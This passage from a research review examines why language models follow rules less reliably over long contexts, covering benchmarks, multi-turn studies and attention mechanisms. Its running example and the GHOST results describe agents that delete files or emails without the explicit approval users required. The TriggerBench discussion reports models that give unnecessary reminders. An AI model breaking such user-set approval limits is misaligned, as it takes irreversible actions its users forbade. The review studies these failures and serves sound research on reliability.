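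Candussio and colleagues also steered Gemma's activations away from the features for the forbidden concepts. This raised compliance from 34.0% to 55.7%, so those features seem to contribute to Gemma's use of the forbidden words. But they removed the list from the prompt for this test. To find out whether the features also help Gemma obey the list, they would have to steer with the list in place.

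### Prohibitions over many turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of prohibitions and requirements, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model investigated a simulated fault in a web application. In the second turn, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

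In Mistral Large 3, adherence to the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the model included the required incident number 100% of the time. Results for individual rules are available for four models. The table gives adherence at turn 5 and turn 25, with 30 trials for nearly every figure:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
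| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with "AUDIT-OK" | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
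| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

These figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title does. The models kept following most of the prohibitions, and nearly all of the decay is in one rule about bullet points and, for Mistral, another about code blocks. Gemma followed every rule. In Qwen, the required ending failed more often than four of the five prohibitions did. The bullet-point rule in the policy file also combines a requirement with a prohibition: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points."

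Gamage attributes the decay to attention that spreads over a growing text, but didn't measure attention. Another possible explanation is that the models imitate their own earlier replies. Once a model has written the incident number several times, or has used bullet points, it can continue the pattern. Gamage acknowledges this possibility but objects that requirements would then have held from the start, whereas Nemotron often missed them at turn 5. This seems to be weak evidence, because Nemotron had written only a few replies by then since reading the rules. Its adherence to all three requirements was also higher in the later trials, as one would expect if it learned from its own examples. Researchers could settle the matter by editing the history so that every earlier reply obeys all the rules, which Gamage proposes but leaves to later work.

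In another version of the experiment, the models also had 20 long tool descriptions in their context, about 10,000 tokens in all. With these, Mistral's adherence to the bullet-point rule was already down to 50% at turn 5. To separate the effect of the content from that of the length, Gamage ran a control with neutral text of similar length, but only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The content explained 62% of the added failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. These results may not apply to Mistral or Qwen, and there is no breakdown by rule for Gemini or Llama.

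### Prohibitions under added workload

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the opposite pattern. Three models received short prompts with one formatting rule each, such as "Do not use commas in your response", and an additional task after it. The table gives the change in adherence, in percentage points, when that task was an arithmetic problem:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
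|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each rule had only six prompts, each run three times, so a single prompt that always fails can lower the score by 17 points. But the prohibitions also held in a separate test with up to five rules at once, where all three models obeyed the comma rule every time and the ban on certain words at least 99% of the time.

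Mittal explains this by analogy with human prospective memory. A ban on commas applies at every token, so the model has repeated chances to apply it, while a required ending only matters hundreds of tokens later. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since every token is also a chance to break the ban. In one of Mittal's examples, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, and then used two in the arithmetic that followed. It seems to have applied the rule only to the first task.

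Some of the failures with required endings may have a similar cause. One prompt asked for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then added a news article to summarise. The model o4-mini ended the song correctly and wrote the summary below it. Mittal's program counted this as a violation, but a person might well have thought the instruction applied only to the song.

### Why the two studies disagree

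Gamage's models had up to 23 turns between reading the rules and writing the report, and could copy successes and mistakes from their earlier replies. Copying would help them include the incident number but make them more likely to break the bullet-point rule. Mittal's models wrote a single reply, so they had no earlier replies to copy. There was also much less text between reading a rule and applying it, since Mittal's prompts with an arithmetic problem averaged about 140 tokens and the replies about 620.

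The requirements also differed. A model can put an incident number anywhere in a report, but it must write a closing phrase at the right point. The closing marker was also the least reliable requirement in Gamage's Qwen and Nemotron trials, so the two studies agree on this. The timing of the required action may therefore matter more than whether the rule is a requirement or a prohibition.

The strength of the habit probably matters too, as in Rana's experiment. Bullet points suit an incident report far more than the word "however" does, and of these two bans, the models often broke only the one on bullet points. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because commas are among the most common symbols in English and the models avoided them almost perfectly. Mittal took the comma rule from IFEval, a public benchmark released in 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar rules.

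A fair test would state the same rule as a requirement and as a prohibition, for example "keep every file unless I agree to its removal" and "never delete a file without asking me", and hold the habit, the timing and the earlier replies constant. None of these studies did this, and they all tested words and formatting rather than commands that an agent runs. The deletion rule is worded as a prohibition, but it may have more in common with Mittal's fragile endings than with the ban on commas. Following it requires the agent to stop and ask at one particular moment, and 20,000 tokens may pass before then.

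## How much does adherence fall with distance?

In the running example, 20,000 tokens separate the deletion rule from the delete command. It is natural to ask how much safer the files would be if the gap were only 200 tokens. Few experiments answer this directly, because a longer session usually differs from a shorter one in several ways at once:

- *Distance*, the number of tokens between the rule and the action. *PACE* (2026) isolates it by fixing coding sessions at 100,000 tokens and moving only the definitions that the model needs at the end. But its purpose is to test software that discards some of a model's stored intermediate results, so it doesn't measure the effect of distance on an unmodified model.
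- *Total length*. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, increased it in one test without increasing the distance, by putting padding before the relevant text.
- *Number of turns*. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, followed models through conversations of 50 turns.
- *Competing content*, such as text that resembles or contradicts the rule. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, kept the length the same and changed what filled it.
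- *Number of constraints*. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* varies only this, within a single short prompt.

Most other studies insert filler between the constraint and the action, which increases distance and total length together. If the filler is dialogue, the number of turns also grows. *MWE-ECL* (2026), in which an early passage determines what "spill the beans" means at the end, acknowledges that its own design increases distance and length together.

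Longer tasks also tend to be harder. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), the average score of coding agents fell from 83.4% to 23.1% as the tasks required more repairs that depended on one another. The prompts also more than doubled in length, but the score fell even among runs with prompts of similar length. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap* that researchers routinely fail to distinguish between many-step tasks, models that accept long inputs, and systems that keep information between sessions.

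### Recall without action

TriggerBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the most direct test of prospective memory. Early in a conversation, the user mentions a constraint in passing, for example that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. After some unrelated conversation, the user sends a harmless trigger message, such as "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. Other tasks involve appointments, personal rules such as a spending limit, interrupted work, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily switched off.

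The basic conversations average about 2,500 tokens and 16 turns. To make longer ones, Zhang and colleagues inserted other dialogues before the trigger, leaving out any that mentioned the key items. They kept only tasks in which GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder when it saw just the constraint and the trigger, but could not guess it from the trigger alone.

GPT-4o's rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% to below 40% as conversations grew to 100,000 tokens. The rate for the open model Qwen3-235B, with reasoning, fell from 96% to 44%. GPT-4o could still find the information when asked a direct question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?", and answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length.

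Much of GPT-4o's decline happened at short lengths, though. The figure above 90% comes from prompts that contained only the constraint and the trigger. In the basic conversations, GPT-4o had already fallen to 62.9%, so roughly half of the loss came with the first 2,500 tokens. The 62.9% figure includes the coding tasks, which had no recall questions. The starting score is also high partly because the screening kept only tasks that a closely related model could solve when given just the constraint and the trigger.

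Zhang and colleagues tested four models at both 2,500 and 40,000 tokens in three versions of the tasks. The table gives the share of correct responses at the two lengths:

| Model | Reminder due | Reminder due, plus an unrelated request | No reminder due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% → 51.2% | 36.7% → 23.2% | 76.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 68.7% → 37.5% | 35.7% → 19.1% | 69.9% → 82.7% |
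| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.8% → 61.7% | 64.1% → 34.8% | 62.6% → 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% → 92.6% | 91.6% → 78.3% | 43.9% → 39.8% |

In the middle version, the user's last message also asked for something else, such as a Thai restaurant. At 2,500 tokens, this extra request cut GPT-4.1's score from 73.4% to 36.7%, a larger drop than the additional 37,500 tokens caused. In the other three models, the extra request and the extra distance lowered scores by about the same amount. Adherence can therefore depend as much on what else the model is doing when the constraint becomes relevant as on how far back the constraint was stated.

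Mittal found something similar with formatting rules in short prompts. Adding five arithmetic problems lowered compliance by 17 to 19.5 percentage points in the three models tested, while adding a long news article to summarise lowered it by only 2 to 10 points.

### Reminders that nobody needs

GPT-5.2 appears almost unaffected by distance in the first column. The last column covers conversations in which the reminder was no longer due, for example because the taxi driver had already told the user to take the cello. At the short length, GPT-5.2 handled only 43.9% of these correctly and gave an unnecessary reminder in the rest.

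Subtracting the rate of unnecessary reminders from the rate of correct ones roughly measures how well a model distinguishes cases where a reminder is due from cases where none is. Between 2,500 and 40,000 tokens, the difference falls from 42 points to 32 for GPT-5.2 and from 50 to 24 for GPT-4.1. On this measure, GPT-5.2 scores lower in short conversations but declines less as they get longer. The comparison is rough because only three of the five kinds of task have a version in which no reminder is due.

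A model may connect the trigger with the constraint and still not give a reminder. On a sample of the short conversations, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance. Its score rose from 60% to 88% where a reminder was due and fell from 88.3% to 53.3% where none was. They didn't repeat the test at 40,000 tokens, so it is unclear how much of the decline with distance comes from a higher threshold for interrupting.

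The deletion rule differs from most TriggerBench tasks in that the user states outright what the agent should do. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference by adding a request for a reminder to the sentence that introduced the constraint, without revealing what the trigger would be. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores at 2,500 and 40,000 tokens:

| Kind of task | Constraint mentioned in passing | With a request for a reminder |
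|---|---|---|
| Where something is or what state it is in | 57.4% → 31.5% | 100% → 80.6% |
| Appointments and deadlines | 58.7% → 25.9% | 81.1% → 58.0% |
| Personal rules | 96.2% → 90.2% | 99.2% → 98.5% |
| Interrupted work | 96.4% → 73.2% | 98.2% → 89.3% |

With an outright request, the loss between the two lengths ranged from under 1 point to 23 points, depending on the task. These are probably the most relevant TriggerBench figures for a rule that a user states on purpose, although they come from an old model. The average decline therefore depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes.

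### When the trigger repeats the rule's words

Personal rules held up best in both columns, and GPT-4o still followed about 90% of them at 100,000 tokens. In one of these tasks, the user resolves never to spend more than $50 on a single takeout order and later mentions an $80 order, repeating words from the rule. The constraint and trigger share no content words in only 5% of the personal-rule tasks, compared with over 94% of the tasks in the other three rows.

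When the trigger repeats the rule's words, an attention head can easily match the current position to the rule, so the trigger works much like a recall question. "I've arrived" matches nothing in the sentence about the cello, so the model would first have to infer that the user is about to get out of the taxi and may leave something behind.

Word overlap may not be the whole explanation, because the personal rules also state what to do, while a remark about a cello only implies that something needs doing. Better evidence comes from NoLiMa, a retrieval benchmark that removes shared words between the question and the passage that answers it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites NoLiMa results in which 11 of 13 models fell to less than half of their short-text accuracy at 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

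So the distance at which the coding agent stops following the rule may depend on how it phrases its next step. "Now I'll delete the old folder" repeats the rule's key word, while the command `rm -r old/` deletes the folder without using that word, and a call to `refresh.sh` doesn't show that anything will be deleted.

### An approval rule in newer agents

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test close to the deletion example. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get explicit approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the job. The 103 scenarios also cover files, finance, calendars, network requests and scripts, and a program checks what the agent actually did.

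Each scenario comes in four versions. The intervening history is short or long, and the user either repeats the constraint when resuming the task or doesn't. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but violated the constraint:

| Model | Short history, repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
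| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

GPT-5.5's violations came from the combination of a long history and a constraint that wasn't repeated nearby. Neither condition did harm on its own, so neither a general loss of ability in long contexts nor a failure to understand the constraint can explain the violations.

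The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, less than a third of the distance in the running example. They also stretched over 56 to 160 turns, and the design can't separate the effect of turns from that of tokens. An agent may also take the approval rule to apply only to the original clean-up. GPT-5.5's violation rate after a short history was only 1.0%, so that reading can't be common then, but it may seem more natural after a hundred turns about other things.

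Shen and colleagues also calculate how errors compound over long sessions. If each opportunity to violate the constraint carries a risk of at least 1%, the probability of at least one violation in 100 opportunities is at least 63%, however far back the constraint was stated. A company may therefore see most of its accidents in long sessions just because those sessions contain a greater number of risky commands.

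### Does length do harm by itself?

"Lost in the Middle" (2023), the best-known early study of long inputs, found that models retrieved information best from the beginning or end of the input and worst from the middle. The models it tested are long obsolete. The test also asked models a question about a passage, whereas a rule for a coding agent always applies and is not the answer to a question, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out.

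Du and colleagues tested whether longer input still lowers accuracy when retrieval works perfectly. They put filler between short problems and their questions, and had models recite the problems in a separate run. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, without a mistake, but its accuracy on the questions was 24.2% lower than without filler.

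The essays used as filler might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. Accuracy still fell. It also fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for a Mistral model, when the spaces came before the problem, which kept the distance from problem to question the same. When they prevented the model from attending to the filler but kept every other token at its original position, Llama lost 21.1 percentage points on MMLU. Commercial models generally lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on arithmetic problems.

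Liu disputes the conclusion that length alone causes the decline. Liu tested models, most with 3 billion parameters or fewer, on retrieving a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When neutral text surrounded the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked that text, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50%. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, which models never encounter in training, so it can lower accuracy even when ordinary text of the same length doesn't.

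Blank spaces can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. Some of the performance drop that Du and colleagues measured may therefore come from the unusual input rather than its length. But Liu didn't test ordinary filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length may still hurt reasoning in longer texts.

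Liu then replaced the neutral text with other sentences about secret codes, and accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. Codes for other things had little effect at the shorter lengths where Liu could test them separately. However, the question doesn't specify which of the river's codes is correct, so a model that gives one of the others hasn't clearly made a mistake. With dozens of codes for the same river, 11% is also better than chance.

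Wang and Sun, whose experiment Kutomanov also reviews, avoid this ambiguity by asking models for the latest value of each item after a stream of updates. At a fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost 100% of the time with 2 items and less than 5% of the time with 46. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that the number of items mattered more than the amount of text. With the number of items fixed, padding each item to more than twice its length barely changed the success rate.

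Adding unrelated text barely reduced performance in Liu's task but reduced it a lot in TriggerBench. A likely reason is that Liu's question repeats the sentence containing the answer almost word for word, which gives attention a strong cue. Added length may hurt performance mainly when the model has to identify, without such a cue, that an earlier sentence has become relevant.

Zhang and colleagues also used a model's own reasoning as filler. They had Qwen3-235B solve a competition mathematics problem between the constraint and the trigger and kept its full reasoning in the context. The reminder rate fell from about 76% after 3,000 tokens of reasoning to about 40% after 50,000. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47.1% when the model solved the problem and 37.8% when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reminders measure how much capacity the model has to spare.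 That seems premature, because with 272 and 143 runs a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Many of the runs also used the same mathematics problems, which makes the uncertainty larger.

### Many turns

Canaverde and colleagues gave 11 models constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" and checked every reply in 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, the share of correct replies fell by an average of 26% when one constraint was given in the first turn and 38% when three were. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, it fell by at most 12% with one constraint and 25% with three.

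In the most useful comparison, a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, when the conversation was longest. Total length and the number of turns therefore can't be the main cause of the decline. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, possibly because the context by then contained many replies that followed other constraints, which the model could imitate.

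Distance isn't a complete explanation either. In another version, the user added three constraints one at a time. Accuracy was lower than when all three were present from the start, even though two of the constraints were more recent. The model could again have been imitating its early replies, which ignored constraints the user hadn't stated yet.

When a conversation became too long for a model, the software kept only the most recent part. If that ever removed the original constraint, any later failures in that conversation don't show that the model lost track of it.

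### Many constraints

A session can also accumulate so many rules that some fail regardless of distance. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints in one short prompt, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or putting sentences in alphabetical order. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. A constraint's position in the list made almost no difference to whether it was met.

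Part of this is compounding again. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, with independent failures, meets all seven only about 48% of the time. The measured failures were in fact nearly independent. But each constraint also became less reliable as others joined it. The average rate for a single constraint among k was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

which comes to about 41% for eight constraints. The models met all eight at once only 5.7% of the time.

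Many of these constraints are hard even alone, so seven isn't a general limit on how many rules a model can track. When the only constraint was to write a sentence that correctly states its own length, the models succeeded just 22% of the time. Kutomanov used very simple rules, each of which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy.

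Kutomanov also summarises a test from *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) of how many rules a model can follow without breaking any. With 80 rules, almost none of the five models' answers followed them all, regardless of the list's format or position. Many coding agents start with long lists of project rules. If an agent given 80 other rules breaks the deletion rule late in a session, it might also have broken it at the start.

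### What is missing for current models

Most of the models in these studies have been superseded. The newest model in TriggerBench is GPT-5.2, and Liu and Du and colleagues mostly used small open models from 2024 and 2025. The most recent evidence on distance comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 at about 6,000 tokens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) also found that assigned personas drifted over 28 turns in a group of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

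There appears to be no published test of this kind on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, the successors of either, or Gemini 4, although the developers' safety reports may contain related results. It is therefore unknown how often these models would break an approval rule after 20,000 tokens. The older results can't simply be extrapolated, because newer models may notice more often when a rule applies and also give more unnecessary warnings, as GPT-5.2 did.

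The four parts of a good test already exist, but none of these studies combines them all. Researchers could fix the total length and move only the rule, as *PACE* does with its definitions. They could also repeat the rule next to the action in half of the runs, as Shen and colleagues did, and include sessions in which the user has already approved the deletion. Finally, they would need to vary whether the command contains any of the rule's words.

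## What changes inside the model as distance grows?

Models follow a constraint less reliably when thousands of tokens separate it from the action, even though the constraint is still in the context. One possible reason is that attention heads give it less weight as the distance grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chatbots that are now long obsolete, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*.

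Researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One prompt might require replies in French and the other a joyful tone. In each of eight rounds, they also tried a test question in place of the latest message, and a program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt. Average scores across 200 conversations fell markedly within the eight rounds. The tested chatbot also gradually adopted its partner's instruction.

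### Attention drops between turns

To find out why, Li and colleagues tracked π(t), the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt as the model writes token t. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of P tokens would receive

π(t) = P / t

and this share would shrink with every token, whoever wrote it. In the head that the researchers plotted, the share instead stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They explain this with a simplified transformer. In it, the vectors of the model's own tokens stay close to those of the system prompt, while the other speaker's messages add new directions. If that is right, the number of turns matters separately from the number of tokens. For a coding agent, test output and file listings would presumably count as foreign text too.

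The plot covers only 12 conversations and one head of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. Li and colleagues themselves describe the finding as a co-occurrence of drift and falling attention. To go further, they changed the attention. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the system prompt's share with

π′ = π^k

where k lies between 0 and 1, and rescales the other weights so that the total is still one. With k = 0.5, a system prompt that would have received 4% of a head's attention receives 20%. Each of its tokens gets five times as much weight, and every other token gets a sixth less.

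Split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt, kept LLaMA2-chat-70B closer to that prompt, but stronger increases lowered the model's score on the MMLU test more. For the same drop in MMLU score, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in a conversation. This is causal evidence that attention to the system prompt affects adherence. It doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift, because increasing attention could improve adherence even if attention had not faded.

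Attention to a constraint also correlates with success in short prompts, where distance plays no part. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) treated factual questions as containing constraints that the answer must satisfy. In a question about when a basketball player was born, for example, the player's name is the constraint. Across more than 40,000 prompts, Llama-2 models were right more often when they attended more to the constraint. A linear classifier that received only the attention weights on the constraint's tokens predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did.

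This evidence is only correlational. The attention weights also predicted how famous a player was (rank correlation of at least 0.65), so attention and accuracy may both depend on how much the model learned about that player in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found errors where the model did attend to the constraint.

### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not how much of an early sentence is still present in the activations later on. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured that directly. (The title refers to black holes, which retain almost nothing of what fell into them. Physicists express this by saying that black holes have no hair.)

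The experiment starts with two prompts that differ in some way. One might mention rain in Paris and the other snow. Xiang appended the same human-written passage to both and recorded the residual stream at the same token of the passage in each run. Since the passage is identical, any difference between the two runs must come from the prompt:

Δ(t) = h(x′, c, t) − h(x, c, t)

Here x and x′ are the prompts, c is the shared passage, t is the number of tokens since the prompt, and h is the residual stream at a given layer. The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance:

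size of Δ(t) ∝ t^(−α)

With α = 1, the difference would halve whenever the distance doubles, which is what happens to a prompt's share of evenly spread attention. In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. For α = 0.6, the difference at 1,024 tokens, relative to its size at 16 tokens, is

(1,024 / 16)^(−0.6) = 64^(−0.6) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. The ends of the range give 10% and 5%. If the same law held up to 20,000 tokens, about 1.4% would be left, but Xiang's measurements stop at about 2,000.

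A small difference might still be easy to read if the activations otherwise varied little. Xiang therefore compared the difference with the variation caused by different passages. In the trained models, that variation stayed about the same at every distance, so the prompt became harder to read as the difference shrank.

The kind of difference between the prompts had surprisingly little effect on how fast its trace faded. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, the smallest model, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed in one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. A bigger difference leaves a larger initial trace, but the trace doesn't fade more slowly. Part of the fading was a change in the trace's direction rather than its size. Xiang's main measure averages the difference over several passages, so parts that point in different directions cancel out. Without this cancellation, the exponent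 in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. A linear probe with a fixed direction would therefore stop detecting the prompt somewhat before its trace fades from the activations.

### Reading the prompt directly or through later tokens

Xiang also measured untrained models with random weights, which lost information about the prompt more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. To explain this, Xiang separated two paths by which information about the prompt reaches a later token. On the direct path, an attention head reads the prompt itself. On the relay path, the head reads a token of the passage that already carries information about the prompt.

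In the first layer there is only the direct path, because no passage token carries information from the prompt yet. In the deeper layers of untrained Pythia-160m, the relay path accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference at the end of the passage, and its contribution hardly faded. Early in training, between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens), the relay path began to lose information, and α in the last layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68. In the fully trained model, the contributions of the two paths partly cancel, so Xiang could no longer tell how much of the fading each one caused.

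Faster forgetting may simply be part of predicting text well. The passages came from Wikipedia and were unrelated to the prompts, so knowing the weather in Paris doesn't help a model predict them. When Xiang shuffled the passages' sentences, the deeper layers of the trained models forgot the prompt more slowly. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives those layers something more relevant to attend to, but didn't test this.

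The theorem in the title gives an upper limit on the difference in the last layer:

‖Δ(t)‖ ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the prompt, L the number of layers and C a constant that depends on the model. The division by t comes from the same limited spread of logits that causes attention dispersion, and the logarithms come from the relay path, which has another chance to pass information on in each layer. The limit only becomes informative when t is much larger than P · e^D, where D is the gap between a query's highest and lowest logits. In the first layers of trained Pythia-160m, D was typically 17 or 18, so e^D is over ten million. For a prompt of 30 tokens, the theorem says nothing useful until the text is hundreds of millions of tokens long. The measured values of α therefore neither confirm nor contradict it.

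Xiang's measurements have limits too. The five models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and most prompts were a single sentence. More importantly, nothing in the passages made the prompt relevant again, so the experiment measures how much of a prompt lingers in the activations, not whether the model can go back to it. The deletion rule could fade from a model's activations during 20,000 tokens of other work, and the model could still look it up when the delete command comes up.

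### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether the prompt fades because its share of attention shrinks, Xiang added a bonus to the logits with which later tokens attend to the prompt:

s · ln((q + 1) / P)

where q is the position of the later token and s the strength. If attention were otherwise even, s = 1 would exactly cancel the shrinkage. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. The table gives the results for the last layer of Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase is a cost. The last column follows from α.

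| Bonus | α | Change in perplexity | Difference left at 1,024 tokens, relative to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | – | 7% |
| prompt, s = 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 14% |
| prompt, s = 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 35% |
| control, s = 0.5 | 0.63 | +1.3% | 7% |
| control, s = 1 | 0.53 | +10.3% | 11% |

The bonus on the prompt slowed the fading far more than the control did, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The control had some effect because the first tokens of the passage carry traces of the prompt. A version tuned separately for each head stopped the fading altogether but raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the altered network may no longer work the way the original does.

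Xiang also tried the bonus on an actual instruction, "answer only in French", with small instruction-tuned models. When Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 2,048 tokens, the bonus raised the share of texts entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of the larger model's texts that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended.

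Without any bonus, the larger model stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations with a user who wrote in English. A bonus that grew with distance raised this to 84% at one strength and 91% at another, and constant bonuses of the same average sizes raised it to 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations in each condition, all these differences could be due to chance. If fading were the main cause of the failures, the growing bonus should help more than the constant one, but Xiang found no clear advantage. As with split-softmax, extra attention to an instruction can improve adherence even if fading didn't cause the failures.

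### What the text itself carries forward

In most of these measurements, a person had written the text after the prompt. When a model writes it, the text can contain information about the prompt, and later tokens can get that information without attending to the prompt. Xiang let models write freely from pairs of prompts and trained a classifier to identify which prompt had been used from a short stretch of the output alone. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But it still identified the language of the prompt 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%.

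When the text that followed was the same, a difference in language faded inside the model about as fast as a one-word change. So the models probably kept to a language because the recent text was in that language, which also means that a slip into another language can perpetuate itself. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts switched language at some point, mostly to Chinese. These results come from only three pairs of prompts per model, and the link between the recent text and the model's persistence is inferred from two separate measurements.

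When a constraint shapes every sentence, each new sentence thus reinforces it. The same process may explain why Li and colleagues' chatbots took on their partners' instructions, since each joyful message from the partner added more joyful text to the context. The deletion rule is reinforced this way only if the agent mentions it or writes a plan that reflects it. Even then, the text reinforces only what it contains. A plan to archive last year's log files, for example, gives the model no guidance on an old folder of photos.

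### Why attention weights mislead

Attention weights are easy to record, but they are an unreliable measure of how well a model is keeping track of a rule. Trained models put much of their attention on a token that carries almost no information, called an attention sink. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the first token, a marker for the beginning of the text, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

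An attention sink can receive most of a head's attention weight and still contribute little to the output, because the head multiplies each token's weight by that token's value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08 to the output, while a weight of 0.02 on a vector of length 10 contributes 0.2. The weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant to the head, putting most of the weight on a token with a very short vector changes the output least.

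Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose vector is the shortest, so the head is in effect idle. A head that reads the deletion rule might work the same way, giving the rule almost no attention for 20,000 tokens and then a great deal at the delete command. Its average attention to the rule would be close to zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had lost the rule.

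Sinks also limit how far the influence of a word spreads. Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt and compared the effect on Gemma 7B with and without the marker at the beginning. Without the marker, the change affected the representations of the other tokens much more. This suggests that sinks could contribute to the fading that Xiang measured, but they can't have started it in Pythia-160m, because the prompt was already fading faster by step 512, while the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention at step 1,000.

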